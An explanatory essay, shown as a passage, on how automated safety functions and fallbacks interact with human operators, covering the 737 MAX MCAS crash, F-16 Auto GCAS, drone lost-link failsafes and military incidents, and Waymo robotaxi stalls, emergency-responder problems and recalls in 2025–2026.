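The left angle-of-attack sensor failed just after take-off from Addis Ababa and triggered MCAS repeatedly, Ethiopia's transport minister said in Africanews' *Ethiopia state investigators releases final report on deadly 2019 Boeing 737* (2022). The pilots switched off the stabiliser motor but couldn't turn the hand wheel. Investigators concluded that the wheel was "not movable" above 220 knots if the stabiliser was 2.5° or more out of position, according to Aviation Week's *ET302 Interim Report Fingers MAX Flight-Control System, Offers No Analysis*.

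The force of air on the stabiliser rises roughly with the square of the airspeed, so a wheel that turns easily at low speed can be immovable at high speed. Pulling back on the column adds to the load on the mechanism. Letting go would ease the load, but the nose would drop.

The crew switched the motor back on so they could use the thumb switches, but this also restored power to MCAS, which pushed the nose down again. The Independent reported that the aircraft hit the ground six minutes after take-off at around 575 mph. All 157 people on board died.

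Ethiopian investigators blamed Boeing alone in their final report, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023). The NTSB disputed their account of the sensor, saying the vane had broken off after hitting an object, most likely a bird. It also called their criticism of the missing MCAS documentation misleading, since Boeing had sent the information to every MAX operator four months earlier. France's BEA (2023) accepted the findings on MCAS but wanted more analysis of what the crew did before it activated.

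Asking pilots to keep their speed down is reasonable, because these pilots could have turned the trim wheel by hand if the aircraft had been slower. But that does little to excuse the design. Bird strikes are common, and one broken angle-of-attack vane should not make an airliner move its stabilizer against its pilots' commands.

### The F-16's automatic recovery

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, intervenes far more drastically than MCAS did. It predicts the jet's path from its GPS position and altitude and compares that path with a stored terrain map. If a crash is imminent, it first prompts the pilot to act. If the pilot doesn't, it rolls the jet upright, pulls a 5-g climb and then hands control back, according to Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*.

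Shapiro describes an F-16 student who blacked out in a turn of more than 8 g. His jet fell from an altitude of over three miles to below 4,400 feet while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. The jet was less than four seconds from the ground when Auto GCAS pulled it out of the dive.

The designers ranked three requirements for Auto GCAS: do no harm, avoid interfering with the pilot, and prevent collisions, in that order. Fighter pilots fly close to the ground on purpose, and if the system kept interrupting legitimate low flying, they would want to turn it off. Auto GCAS therefore waits until almost the last moment to act, and Defence Blog notes that the pilot can override it.

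The number of pilots the system is credited with saving has risen steadily. Shapiro counted four saves by 2016. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft saved, and Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. These figures come from the organisations that developed the system, but a jet that recovers while its pilot is unconscious is a very clear case of a life saved.

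A count of saves doesn't measure how often the system intervenes when it shouldn't. Before the system entered service, testers recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. That is a strong result, but it is still statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to about one in 560.

Flying a working aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths (Weber, *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, 2024), and the laboratory says Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these crashes. The system moved to the F-35 in 2019, and the Air Force was still upgrading the F-16 version in spring 2026 (U.S. Air Force, *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system*, 2026).

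### DJI removes its no-fly zones

For about a decade, drones made by the Chinese company DJI would not fly in certain areas, such as around major airports. Pilots could unlock some zones themselves with a verified account. To unlock the strictest zones, they had to send DJI proof of permission.

On January 13, 2025, DJI announced that it was ending these restrictions in the United States, as it had already done in much of Europe. The app now shows the Federal Aviation Administration's zones and warns pilots who approach them, but pilots can dismiss the warning and keep flying.

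DJI argued that the law makes the operator responsible for a flight and that US regulators don't require geofencing. It also pointed to Remote ID, which broadcasts a drone's identity and position, as a newer way for the authorities to find offenders. The old geofencing locks had sometimes delayed people with permission to fly, including emergency services.

Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, objected that geofencing had contributed significantly to aviation safety and that the change would matter most for pilots who know little about airspace rules. Four days before the change, a small drone had hit a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles and damaged its wing. The collision isn't evidence against the new policy, since it happened under the old one, but it showed the danger a small drone can pose to other aircraft.

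Schulman's objection is stronger for airports. Remote ID helps the police find a pilot after a drone has entered a flight path, while a geofence can keep the drone out. DJI is right that a lock is harmful if a rescue team has to wait for a company to approve its paperwork, but faster unlocking for authorised users could address this without removing the lock for everyone else.

### What separates good overrides from bad ones

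Boeing says the redesigned MCAS activates only if both angle-of-attack sensors agree. When two sensors disagree, the system can detect a fault but can't identify which sensor is wrong, so the function has to switch itself off. With a third sensor, the system could identify a single faulty sensor by majority vote.

Boeing could originally use a single sensor because it had classed an unintended activation in normal flight as "major" instead of "hazardous". KNKT explained that for a hazardous failure, the sensors must have less than a one-in-ten-million chance of failing, which generally means using two. Boeing based the lower rating on the optimistic assumption that pilots would promptly recognise the problem and trim it out.

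The limit on a protective function's authority has to cover everything the function can do before a person regains control, including repeated activations. Boeing's simulator tests of unintended MCAS activation covered a 0.6° stabilizer movement, but not the later 2.5° limit or repeated activations. The revised MCAS activates only once in response to a false reading, and pilots can always overpower it with the control column. Auto GCAS has much more authority, but only for a few seconds.

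**Visible activation.** The trim wheels in the cockpit spun whenever the stabiliser moved, so pilots had a physical sign that MCAS was working. But the shaking control column may have drowned out the wheels' noise, and their spinning didn't show which function was turning them or why. A message that the two sensors disagreed would have helped, but a software error had disabled it on aircraft without an optional display, which Lion Air hadn't bought. A robot that slows near a wall should likewise show its operator that a distance limit is responsible, or the operator may look for a fault in the motors.

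The operator must be able to take back control from a protective function in the conditions that make doing so necessary. The MAX's hand wheel did not meet this requirement at high speed. Letting operators take back control also lets a mistaken operator defeat the protection, and whether a machine should defer to mistaken people is a central question in research on corrigibility. This risk is relatively small for Auto GCAS, because a pilot who has blacked out can't press the override.

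## What a machine does when contact with its operator is lost

The operator of a drone or a mobile robot often has only a radio channel to control it, whereas the pilots fighting MCAS had their hands on the controls. If that channel fails, which is called a lost link, the operator can no longer override the machine. It then follows instructions written before it set off, so the operator has only as much influence as those instructions allow.

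### From silence to a pre-set behaviour

A machine can't detect a broken link directly. All it can detect is that messages have stopped arriving. The operator's equipment therefore sends a short signal at regular intervals, known as a heartbeat, even when there is nothing to command. The machine's software then follows a simple routine:

1. Restart a timer whenever a heartbeat arrives.
2. Count the heartbeats that fail to arrive on time.
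3. Treat the link as lost once the count reaches a set limit.
4. Give control to a fallback controller, a pre-set controller that takes charge when the normal one fails or someone orders a stop.

A machine that loses contact with its operator can't tell the cause from the loss of signal alone. ArduPilot's *GCS Failsafe*, part of the manual for an open-source autopilot, lists several events that stop the heartbeat signal from the ground station: the operator switching the station off, the aircraft flying out of range, a radio at either end losing power, or a wire coming loose. Turning back would restore contact if the aircraft had flown out of range, but not if a wire had come loose. The designer has to choose one response without knowing which of these events will have happened.

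The *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* guide for PX4, another open-source autopilot, warns that a vehicle under manual control keeps flying on the last stick position it received until the timeout expires. If the pilot was pushing forward when the radio failed, the drone keeps flying forward. The guide therefore tells users to keep this timeout short.

Ground vehicles often wait longer before responding to a lost link. According to ArduPilot's *Rover Failsafes*, the default is five seconds without a heartbeat from the ground station. A rover moving at 1.5 m/s covers 7.5 m in that time. If no ground station has ever connected, this failsafe stays inactive whatever its settings. That is convenient for someone driving without a laptop, but an operator whose laptop never connected may wrongly assume that the failsafe is on.

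### How many missed messages to allow

A short timeout stops the machine quickly when the link fails, but it also causes false stops when a working link drops a few messages.

Suppose a robot should receive a message every 0.1 s, and each message has a 5% chance of getting lost, independently of the others. If *p* is the chance of losing a message, the average number of messages before *n* misses in a row is:

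(1/*p*ⁿ − 1) / (1 − *p*)

For three misses, this gives about 8,420 messages, or 14 minutes. The table also shows how far a robot moving at 1.5 m/s travels before it reacts, if the link fails just after a message arrives.

| Misses allowed | Average time between false stops | Delay | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14 minutes (about four an hour) | 0.3 s | 0.45 m |
| 4 | 4.7 hours | 0.4 s | 0.60 m |
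| 5 | 94 hours | 0.5 s | 0.75 m |

Each extra miss the robot waits for makes false stops about 20 times rarer and lets it travel another 15 cm before braking. The braking distance doesn't change. Waiting for five misses looks like an easy choice unless the robot works within 75 cm of people. Six might be better for a large fleet, because a hundred robots that each stop falsely once in 94 hours will produce a false stop about every 56 minutes.

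### Why bursts break the estimate

The calculation assumes that messages are lost independently, but radio losses rarely are. A robot may pass behind steel shelving, a drone may bank so that its body blocks the antenna, or a device may lose contact while switching between Wi-Fi access points. Each of these interruptions lasts longer than 0.1 s, so after one missed message, the next is more likely to be missed too.

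Suppose the link still loses 5% of its messages overall, but the chance of a loss rises to 50% if the previous message was lost. Out of 36,000 messages an hour, 1,800 go missing, in about 900 bursts with an average length of two. One burst in sixteen reaches five misses, so the robot would stop falsely about 56 times an hour, compared with once in 94 hours if losses were independent. Raising the limit from three consecutive misses to five would cut false stops by a factor of 4, compared with 400 for independent losses.

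A regular obstruction can be worse. A robot that loses contact for one second in every 20 also has a 5% loss rate, but it would stop 180 times an hour with either limit. To keep moving through each gap of ten messages, it would need a limit of eleven misses, and it would then travel 1.65 m before reacting to a real failure. An engineer choosing the limit therefore needs to measure how long the gaps last where the robot will work, because the average loss rate does not show this.

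Bursts also affect several machines at once. If an access point in a warehouse fails, every robot connected to it may stop within the same second, and some may block the aisles that staff use to reach the others.

### Responding in stages

A mild response first and a drastic one later can ease the trade-off. For most failsafes, PX4 by default makes the vehicle hold its position for a set number of seconds before it flies home or lands, which gives the user time to notice and override the failsafe. Users can lengthen this delay for long-range flights with a patchy link, or set it to zero. A drone loses very little by pausing needlessly for two seconds, so the time limit for pausing can be short even if the limit for flying home is long.

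Fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in mid-air, but they can respond to a lost link in stages. ArduPilot's *Plane Failsafe Function* describes a short failsafe followed by a long one. By default, the long failsafe sends the aircraft back to its launch point. When the radio signal returns, the autopilot displays a message that the long failsafe has cleared, but it doesn't switch back to the earlier flight mode.

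An aircraft that flies itself home after losing its link may continue to do so when the link returns, until the pilot selects another mode. This prevents an aircraft at the edge of radio range from alternating between two modes, but it can also cause the kind of mode confusion that Degani and Heymann studied. A pilot who sees the link come back may expect the sticks to work as they did before it was lost, while the aircraft is still flying itself home.

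### When each fallback is dangerous

No fallback is safe everywhere, and the operator usually has to choose one before knowing where the link will fail.

- **Hold.** A hovering drone uses up its battery, and if it has lost satellite positioning as well as its radio link, it may drift. A ground robot that holds its position may block a fire exit. A robotaxi waiting in a traffic lane for remote staff has the same problem on a larger scale.
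- **Land.** The drone comes down on whatever is below it, which may be a lake, a motorway or a crowd.
- **Return.** The direct route home may pass through a hill or a building that the pilot had flown around. A drone launched from a boat may return to a patch of open water. With a headwind, it may not have enough charge to get back at all.
- **Continue.** This suits a survey flight over empty fields, and ArduPilot lets users ignore a lost ground station during an automatic mission. But if the operator was about to cancel the mission because people had walked into the field, nobody can now do so.
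- **Stop.** This usually suits a ground robot. PX4's options for drones include "disarm", which switches off the motors. That is harmless on the ground and drops the drone if it is flying.

Users can also disable the fallback, leaving the machine with no special response to lost contact. This is worst under manual control, because the machine's last command may have been to move.

Returning is probably the best default for a drone flying over open country, because it brings the machine back towards its operator and often restores the link on the way. But it requires far more of the machine than stopping does, and several military aircraft have failed to come back. The machine must know where it is, and its navigation software and flight controls must still work.

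### The Fire Scout near Washington

On August 2, 2010, the US Navy was testing an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter weighing up to 3,150 pounds, from its Patuxent River air station in Maryland. About 75 minutes after take-off, the ground operators lost contact. The helicopter was programmed to return to base if it lost contact, but a Navy officer said this "did not happen as planned," according to AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace*. The helicopter instead veered northwest and entered the restricted airspace around Washington, DC, FlightGlobal (2010) reported from the Navy's account.

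Captain Tim Dunigan told Aviation Week that an unmanned helicopter flew 23 miles after losing its link to its operators, according to The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010). In CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace*, a Navy spokesman said it was about 40 miles from Washington. The operators regained control by switching to another ground control station.

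The Navy blamed a "software anomaly" that let the aircraft depart from its programmed procedures. It restricted Fire Scout flights and wrote a software fix. The Register also reported that an unfortunate action by a user had contributed, which the Navy statement quoted by FlightGlobal doesn't mention. In both accounts, the helicopter lost its link and then its fallback failed. The Navy's account doesn't support the headline's suggestion that the machine went rogue.

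The Navy pointed out that its Fire Scouts had flown more than 1,000 hours since December 2006. Those hours are weak evidence that the lost-link code works, because it takes control only when the link fails, and a fleet can fly for years without that happening in every situation that matters. To find faults of this kind, testers have to cut the link on purpose, at different points in a flight and with different commands under way.

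The second ground station saved the aircraft. A backup channel can restore the operator's control, whereas a fallback controller can only operate the machine without the operator. But a second station helps only if the fault is on the ground or in the channel, not if the aircraft's own receiver has failed.

### The armed Reaper over Afghanistan

On September 13, 2009, the US Air Force lost control of an MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone, during a combat mission. The drone stayed on a course that would have taken it out of Afghan airspace, so a manned aircraft "took proactive measures" to bring it down, according to the Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan*. The Reaper hit a mountainside in northern Afghanistan, and the Air Force had no reports of injuries or damage to civilian property.

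The manned aircraft, an F-15E fighter, fired a Sidewinder missile. Air Force spokesman Frank Hartnett said commanders gave the order only "after exhausting all options to establish positive control", as quoted in Smithsonian magazine's *Robot airplane goes AWOL, gets shot down*.

The Reaper was armed, according to Pentagon documents published by WikiLeaks, though the official announcement doesn't say whether it was. The New York Times reported on the documents, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* (2010) summarised them. In this account, the drone was heading for Tajikistan when the missile knocked out its engine. Its controller then regained control at the last minute and steered it into the mountain. The Daily Herald also describes the Reaper as armed and says US jets shot it down as it neared Tajikistan.

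These accounts differ on whether the missile or the controller brought the Reaper down, and the official wording is vague enough to fit both. If the leaked version is right, the controller regained control too late to save the aircraft but in time to choose where it crashed.

The announcement doesn't explain why the operators lost control of the drone or why it held its course. It may have had no usable fallback, or a fault may have disabled the fallback along with the link. The difference matters to an engineer, but the commanders had to make the same decision either way, because an armed aircraft was about to enter another country and nobody could turn it round.

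Smaller Predator drones have also failed to return. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force officials release MQ-1 accident report* (2009) describes one carrying a Hellfire missile that crashed after losing contact with its ground station on April 20, 2009. Aviation Today's *Lost Satellite Link Caused 2017 MQ-1B Mishap* (2019) describes another that lost its satellite link about 16 hours into a mission in September 2017. The Air Force couldn't re-establish the link, for "unknown reasons", and still didn't know where the aircraft was when it released its findings sixteen months later.

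These incidents show that an operator can't count on a lost-link routine alone, particularly if the aircraft is armed. They aren't evidence of how often such routines fail, because an aircraft that loses contact and flies home as planned rarely makes the news.

### The humanoid on the floor in Beijing

In August 2026, a video from the World Robot Conference in Beijing showed a humanoid robot on its back, thrashing its arms and legs while staff tried to hold it down. NDTV (2026) wrote that the robot's remote-control connection had "reportedly" failed during a demonstration and that the engineers appeared to struggle to power it down. RIA Novosti's *В Пекине гуманоидный робот начал валяться на полу, как "капризный ребенок"* (2026) credited the footage to Cnwest, a Chinese news portal.

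The footage shows the robot thrashing and people trying to restrain it, but the cause is much less certain. NDTV embedded a social media post saying that the remote had "reportedly died", and Pulse Nigeria's *Robot runs wild after remote failure at Beijing World Robot Conference* (2026) attributed the communication failure to unnamed reports. Neither article names the manufacturer or quotes the organisers. Pulse Nigeria says the available reports point to a technical malfunction rather than a robot acting independently. A malfunction is much more likely, but that explanation doesn't come from an investigation.

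The incident is easy to confuse with one in a second video, which shows a different humanoid picking up too much speed in a running test, hitting a barrier and falling backwards with sparks coming from its waist. Adnkronos, an Italian news agency, correctly reported the two as separate malfunctions and connected only the thrashing robot with a failed remote.

Even if the remote did fail, that alone wouldn't make a robot thrash. The robot might have kept carrying out its last walking command after it fell, much as a PX4 drone keeps flying on the last stick position it received until the timeout. It might have been trying to get up, with its balance controller still making corrections as if its feet were on the ground. Or it might have fallen because of a motor or sensor fault, and the staff might have blamed the remote because its buttons had no effect. These are guesses, and the robot's logs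 would help show which is right by recording when the last message arrived, when the robot fell, and which controller was running afterwards.

It is also unknown whether the robot had a stop button on its body or, if it did, whether anyone pressed it. If its only stop control was on the remote, a single failure would have removed both normal control and the means of stopping it.

Cutting the power to a walking humanoid makes it fall, so designers have good reason not to do this every time a few messages are lost. But this robot was already on the floor. A fallback that depended on its posture could have kept it balancing while it was upright and relaxed its motors once it was on its back.

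### Attack drones that finish without their pilots

In the civilian cases, designers try to make the machine less dangerous when contact ends. Some weapons do the opposite and complete their attack.

The war in Ukraine has made lost contact an ordinary engineering problem. Both sides use jammers, transmitters that drown out a drone's radio signals. A small attack drone is most likely to lose contact near its target, where it is close to enemy jammers and low enough for the ground to block the signal. Engineers can avoid radio jamming by controlling the drone through a fibre-optic cable that unspools behind it, or they can give the drone an onboard computer that can fly the last stretch.

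The pilot flies the drone towards the target by video and marks the target on the screen. The software then tracks it from frame to frame and steers towards it. If the link fails, the drone continues towards the target. The pilot has already handed the rest of the attack over to the software and may be unable to take back control.

Suppose a drone flying at 100 km/h locks on to a vehicle 500 m away, which it will reach in 18 seconds. If jamming cuts the link when the drone is 300 m away, the pilot can't call off the attack during the last 11 seconds because no command can reach the drone. The pilot will often have lost the video too, so they may not know that a civilian has walked up to the vehicle, or that the tracker has switched to a different vehicle.

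Armies have long used weapons that nobody can recall, such as artillery shells, and these drones can be defended on the grounds that a person still chose the target a few seconds earlier. That argument is reasonable for an 18-second attack on a tank in an open field, but much weaker for a weapon that flies into an area and searches for anything resembling a tank. In half an hour at the same speed, such a weapon could travel 50 km. Its software would select the target after contact had ended, and the operator would have approved only a description of what to attack.

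A designer could require the weapon to abort unless it kept receiving permission to continue. But an enemy could then stop any attack by jamming the signal, so an army has a strong reason to reject this design. Civilian machines have a milder version of the same weakness. If a delivery robot stops whenever it loses contact with its operator, anyone who can jam its signal can stop it.

The operator's remaining option is to limit, before launch, what the weapon may do on its own. The operator can fix the area, set a time after which the weapon must abort, and require it to abort if the tracker's confidence score for the marked object falls too low. Proposed rules for autonomous weapons rely on similar limits of time, place and target. The first two limits need only a clock and a reliable position, though jamming can disrupt satellite navigation as well as the link. The third is less dependable,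 because the confidence score may stay just as high after the tracker has slipped on to the wrong vehicle.

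## Remote staff, robotaxi fleets and police at the roadside

A drone has no operator while its link is down, but a robotaxi (a driverless taxi) can lack one even when its link works, because the person at the other end is busy with another car. Police officers and firefighters standing next to the robotaxi may have the legal right to order it out of the way, but often they can only use hand signals or call a phone number.

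### Advice and steering from a distance

People use "remote operator" for two different jobs. In remote assistance, the car drives itself while a remote worker gives it advice or permission. In remote driving, the worker steers and controls the speed.

Remote assistance usually begins when the car's software encounters something it can't classify with confidence, such as a lane half blocked by cones, and sends a question to remote staff. A staff member looks at the car's camera images and a map of its surroundings, then answers the question or suggests a path. The software typically checks that suggestion against its sensor data and may reject a path that runs too close to a pedestrian. The car's collision avoidance can therefore override the remote adviser, much as the bank limit on an Airbus overrides the pilot's sidestick.

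Remote driving can get a car out of a situation its software can't handle, but it depends far more on the link. Suppose the camera images take 0.2 s to reach the remote driver and the steering command takes 0.1 s to get back. At 50 km/h the car travels about 4 m in that time, plus the distance it covers while the driver reacts. At 10 km/h it travels less than a metre during the same delay. Remote driving is therefore better suited to moving a stuck car slowly to the kerb than to driving in ordinary traffic. The car also needs a lost-link timer.

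In remote assistance, a delay of three-tenths of a second hardly matters compared with the time before someone opens the request, which depends on staffing. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had 70 remote operators, some of them in the Philippines, for about 3,000 cars in March 2026, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). That is about 43 cars per operator. If those 70 were the whole staff, split over three shifts, each operator on duty would cover about 130 cars.

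Neither ratio is alarming on an ordinary day. If every car sent ten requests a day and each took 30 seconds to answer, the work would keep about ten people busy around the clock. The ratios become a problem when the requests all come at once.

The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the industry should classify a car by what it does while it waits for advice. A level 4 car is supposed to drive within set conditions without ever needing a person to take over. If it can't continue, it should reach a minimal risk condition, the safest state available from where it is, such as parked at the roadside. Smith says that a car deserves the level 4 label if it keeps moving safely or reaches such a state while it waits, but is arguably level 3 if it simply pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver wouldn't. He seems right, because a car that blocks a lane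 until somebody answers depends on a person, even if that person never steers it.

### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights across the city went dark. Fortune (2025) described videos of Waymo cars stopping abruptly with their hazard lights blinking, some in the middle of intersections.

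Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers should, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm before they cross. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that the outage produced a "concentrated spike" in these requests. The resulting backlog delayed the answers, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution during its early deployment. They had worked well enough in smaller outages, but the company hadn't yet adapted them to the size of its fleet.

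Waymo later gave state regulators figures that the city quotes in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were operating in the outage area, and they stopped for more than two minutes 1,593 times. KQED and the county transport authority, SFCTA, both reported the second number as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it counts stops, which averaged nearly two per car.

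In 96% of these stoppages the car eventually drove on by itself. In the other 64 or so, someone had to move it. Waymo told KQED that its roadside crews or tow trucks had retrieved 62 cars and first responders had moved two. The city documented at least four incidents in which first responders moved a car, and it believes its records are an undercount because staff don't stop to fill in forms during an emergency.

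Three of the blocked streets affected the fire department directly:

- The first crew to reach the burning substation found a Waymo in the road and had to move it to let other units in.
- A stalled Waymo held up an ambulance near 7th Street. Staff called the company at 5:28 p.m. and again at 5:55 to ask when help would come, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.
- A Waymo blocked Grant Avenue while a fire crew was trying to get to a building fire. Twenty-one minutes after the city had first told robotaxi companies to avoid the area, a dispatcher was still on hold.

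Dispatchers spent two hours and 36 minutes on 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders. One call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. In an earlier, smaller incident on June 8, 2025, dispatchers called the hotline five times without getting an effective response, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m., but suspending new rides doesn't move cars that are already stuck, and the city received the most reports of trouble between 6 and 8 p.m.

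Emergency calls rose by about 40% during the disruption, but the city says the large majority had nothing to do with robotaxis. It did identify 42 separate incidents involving autonomous vehicles that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday.

The 7,000 crossings suggest that the cars could usually handle a dark signal, but Waymo required them to get permission before moving, and they couldn't get it quickly. Its main remedy was to send the cars information about regional outages so that they cross more decisively. That removes a human check when the streets are especially confusing, but it is a sensible trade if the crossings passed without incident, as Waymo told the city. It only helps with dark signals, though, and the next surge of requests may be about something else.

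### How a queue of requests grows

Suppose 20 staff each need 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they answer 40 a minute. If 300 cars send a request at the same moment, the staff work through them in 15 rounds. The last car gets its answer after 7.5 minutes and the average car after four. Only 80 of the 300 get an answer within two minutes.

That is the best case, because it assumes no more requests arrive. If more arrive, staff can reduce the backlog only with their spare capacity.

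| New requests per minute | Time to clear the original backlog of 300 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7.5 minutes |
| 20 | 15 minutes |
| 30 | 30 minutes |
| 36 | 75 minutes |
| 40 or more | Never |

In a blackout, new requests will almost certainly keep coming, because a car that gets permission to cross at one dark signal drives on to the next, where it may send another request. Waymo's average of nearly two long stops per car fits this pattern but doesn't prove it.

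When remote staff are near capacity, small changes in staffing or answer time can greatly change how long a backlog lasts. With 36 new requests a minute, four extra staff would cut the time to clear the backlog from 75 minutes to 25. Shortening each answer from 30 seconds to 25 would do the same. Having fewer staff or slower answers would lengthen the backlog sharply, and answers probably take longer when the pictures show a gridlocked intersection at night. At the city's March 2026 hearing on the blackout, Waymo's Chinmay Jain said the company analyses demand in detail and can increase remote assistance to match. His colleague Sam Cooper couldn't say how many people it had added to handle surges.

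If staff answer requests strictly in turn, a car blocking an ambulance waits behind cars that are blocking nobody. Moving it to the front would delay each of the others by at most 30 seconds. SFCTA reports that Waymo has since set up a form of triage for operational problems.

Smith also noticed in the pictures from San Francisco that some robotaxis were blocking others. The car at the back of such a line may get its answer first but be unable to act on it. Staff then have to free the cars in the right order, which is difficult if their software treats each car as a separate case. He also suggested, explicitly as speculation, that staff might have sent advice and the cars might have rejected all of it. Waymo's later account of a backlog supports the simpler explanation that staff had more requests than they could answer.

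### Why robotaxis stop together

Many robotaxis can get stuck for the same reason in the same minute, which rarely happens with human drivers. A company that plans its remote staffing as if each car gets stuck independently will have too few people when many cars get stuck at once.

Suppose each of 800 cars needs help 1% of the time, independently of the others. On average, eight need help at once, and the chance that more than 20 do is less than 1 in 10,000, so 20 staff would almost always be enough. But if all 800 cars run the same software and a blackout causes the same problem for them, the number needing help can jump to 300 within minutes. You can't predict such a surge from the average rate of requests, just as you can't predict bursts of lost messages on a radio link from the average rate of loss.

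Besides running the same software, cars in a fleet may use the same mobile network and company servers, and they wait for the same pool of remote staff. Having more staff would not help if the cars lost their connection. Smith noted that a blackout that also took down wireless communications would have left Waymo's cars with no remote assistance.

In a second mass stoppage, on March 31, 2026, more than a hundred cars from Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, froze in Wuhan, China. A shared cause is far more likely than so many separate breakdowns on one day, but the stoppage alone doesn't identify it. If a central server failed, the cars needed a better way to keep driving or park without it, but if a software fault disabled the cars themselves, a working server would not have kept them moving.

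Waymo cars caused more traffic problems in San Francisco during the Fourth of July fireworks in 2026, despite the repairs made after December. KQED reported that city supervisor Bilal Mahmood submitted a letter of inquiry about the problems. A fireworks crowd, like a power cut, puts many cars in the same difficulty at once.

### Police and firefighters without a control

A police officer can stop a human driver by raising a hand, but a robotaxi receives that command only if its software recognises the gesture or someone at the company relays it.

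San Francisco's firefighters have several ways to move a robotaxi, each of which takes a crew member away from the fire. They first try hand signals. If those fail, they talk to the company through the car's outside speaker and microphone. The company's representative can try to reposition the car remotely and, if that fails too, may release control so that the firefighters can move it themselves.

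In a July 2026 letter to robotaxi companies, Jonathan Morrison, administrator of the US road safety regulator NHTSA, described a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other first responders. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances, and failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. *'Public Trust Is Earned'* quotes the letter's statement that such scenes "are not rare or extreme edge cases". Morrison planned to meet the companies by the end of the year and said the agency would keep using its enforcement powers if they didn't fix the problem.

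A 2024 California law, AB 1777, required companies to run a phone line by July 1, 2026 on which first responders can reach a human within 30 seconds. Emergency officials can also declare a temporary restricted zone, which autonomous cars must then leave and may not enter, according to Sierra Daily News. According to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*, companies have two minutes to make their fleets comply and may lose some or all of their permission to operate if they don't. The industry's trade association welcomed the new regulations as clear and workable.

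These rules are a real improvement on a 53-minute hold, but the car may still not move quickly after someone answers the phone. If that person has to pass the problem to remote staff with 300 requests waiting, the car could stay where it is for 7.5 minutes, nearly four times the limit for clearing a zone. An electronic zone works better if the company feeds it directly into the cars' software. The city asked Waymo to do this with its "avoid the area" messages, but at the March hearing Cooper said he couldn't commit to it.

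Existing methods worked reasonably well, after a bad start, in an incident in Phoenix on November 20, 2026. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Video shows Waymo car cross police tape in Phoenix* reported that an empty Waymo drove through tape around a crash scene and got stuck in the intersection. Waymo says an officer had tied the tape to his patrol car while the Waymo was waiting to turn, the tape fell to the road, and the Waymo inched forward. Both accounts agree that the officer then called Waymo's support line and the car left. Waymo adds that the officer had first stopped the car with a hand signal, so he needed the call only to send it elsewhere.

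### The freeway incidents of November 2026

In a traffic break, police cars with their lights on weave slowly across all the lanes of a freeway to hold back traffic while crews work on the road ahead. Drivers have no signs or road markings to follow. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls that his first traffic break confused him, but he stayed behind the police because he figured that an officer swerving with flashing lights probably didn't want to be passed.

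On November 6, 2026, the California Highway Patrol was running a traffic break on Interstate 280 to clear debris when a driverless Waymo tried to get past. Hogan writes that it "tried to blow right by". Potter gives a milder account in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, writing that the car edged towards a gap, hesitated, and fell back into line after a patrol car swerved into its path. The officers had no contact with Waymo before or after the incident.

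The officers got the car to obey by blocking its way. This works on a car that is good at avoiding collisions, but it is a poor way to exercise authority because an officer has to drive in front of a vehicle that isn't obeying. A phone line would not have helped much, since the law allows 30 seconds for somebody to answer, and a car travelling at 100 km/h covers more than 800 m in that time.

On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses driverless cars, barred Waymo from operating or testing them on any of the state's freeways. The day before, three Waymos had driven into a closed construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the department called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people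 were working. The ban lasts until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. On the day of the ban, Waymo also stopped offering freeway rides in its other markets but kept testing with specialists behind the wheel, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026).

The regulator had reason to be strict, because Waymo had already tried to correct this fault. After similar incidents in April and May, the company paused freeway rides and recalled nearly 3,900 cars. One passenger, Elliot Slade, told CBS News that he thought he and his fiancée were going to die when their robotaxi sped up as it drove through a construction zone with police in the distance.

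According to the June recall report, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a car might enter a construction zone because it failed to recognise it, or because it was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". Better cameras would help with the first problem, which is a failure of perception, but not with the second, which is closer to the problem with MCAS on the 737 MAX.

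### The recall over hand signals and closed lanes

On November 19, Waymo filed two more recalls, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. The first concerns closed freeway lanes. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9, with no collisions or injuries. Waymo had no software fix, so its interim remedy was to keep the cars off freeways.

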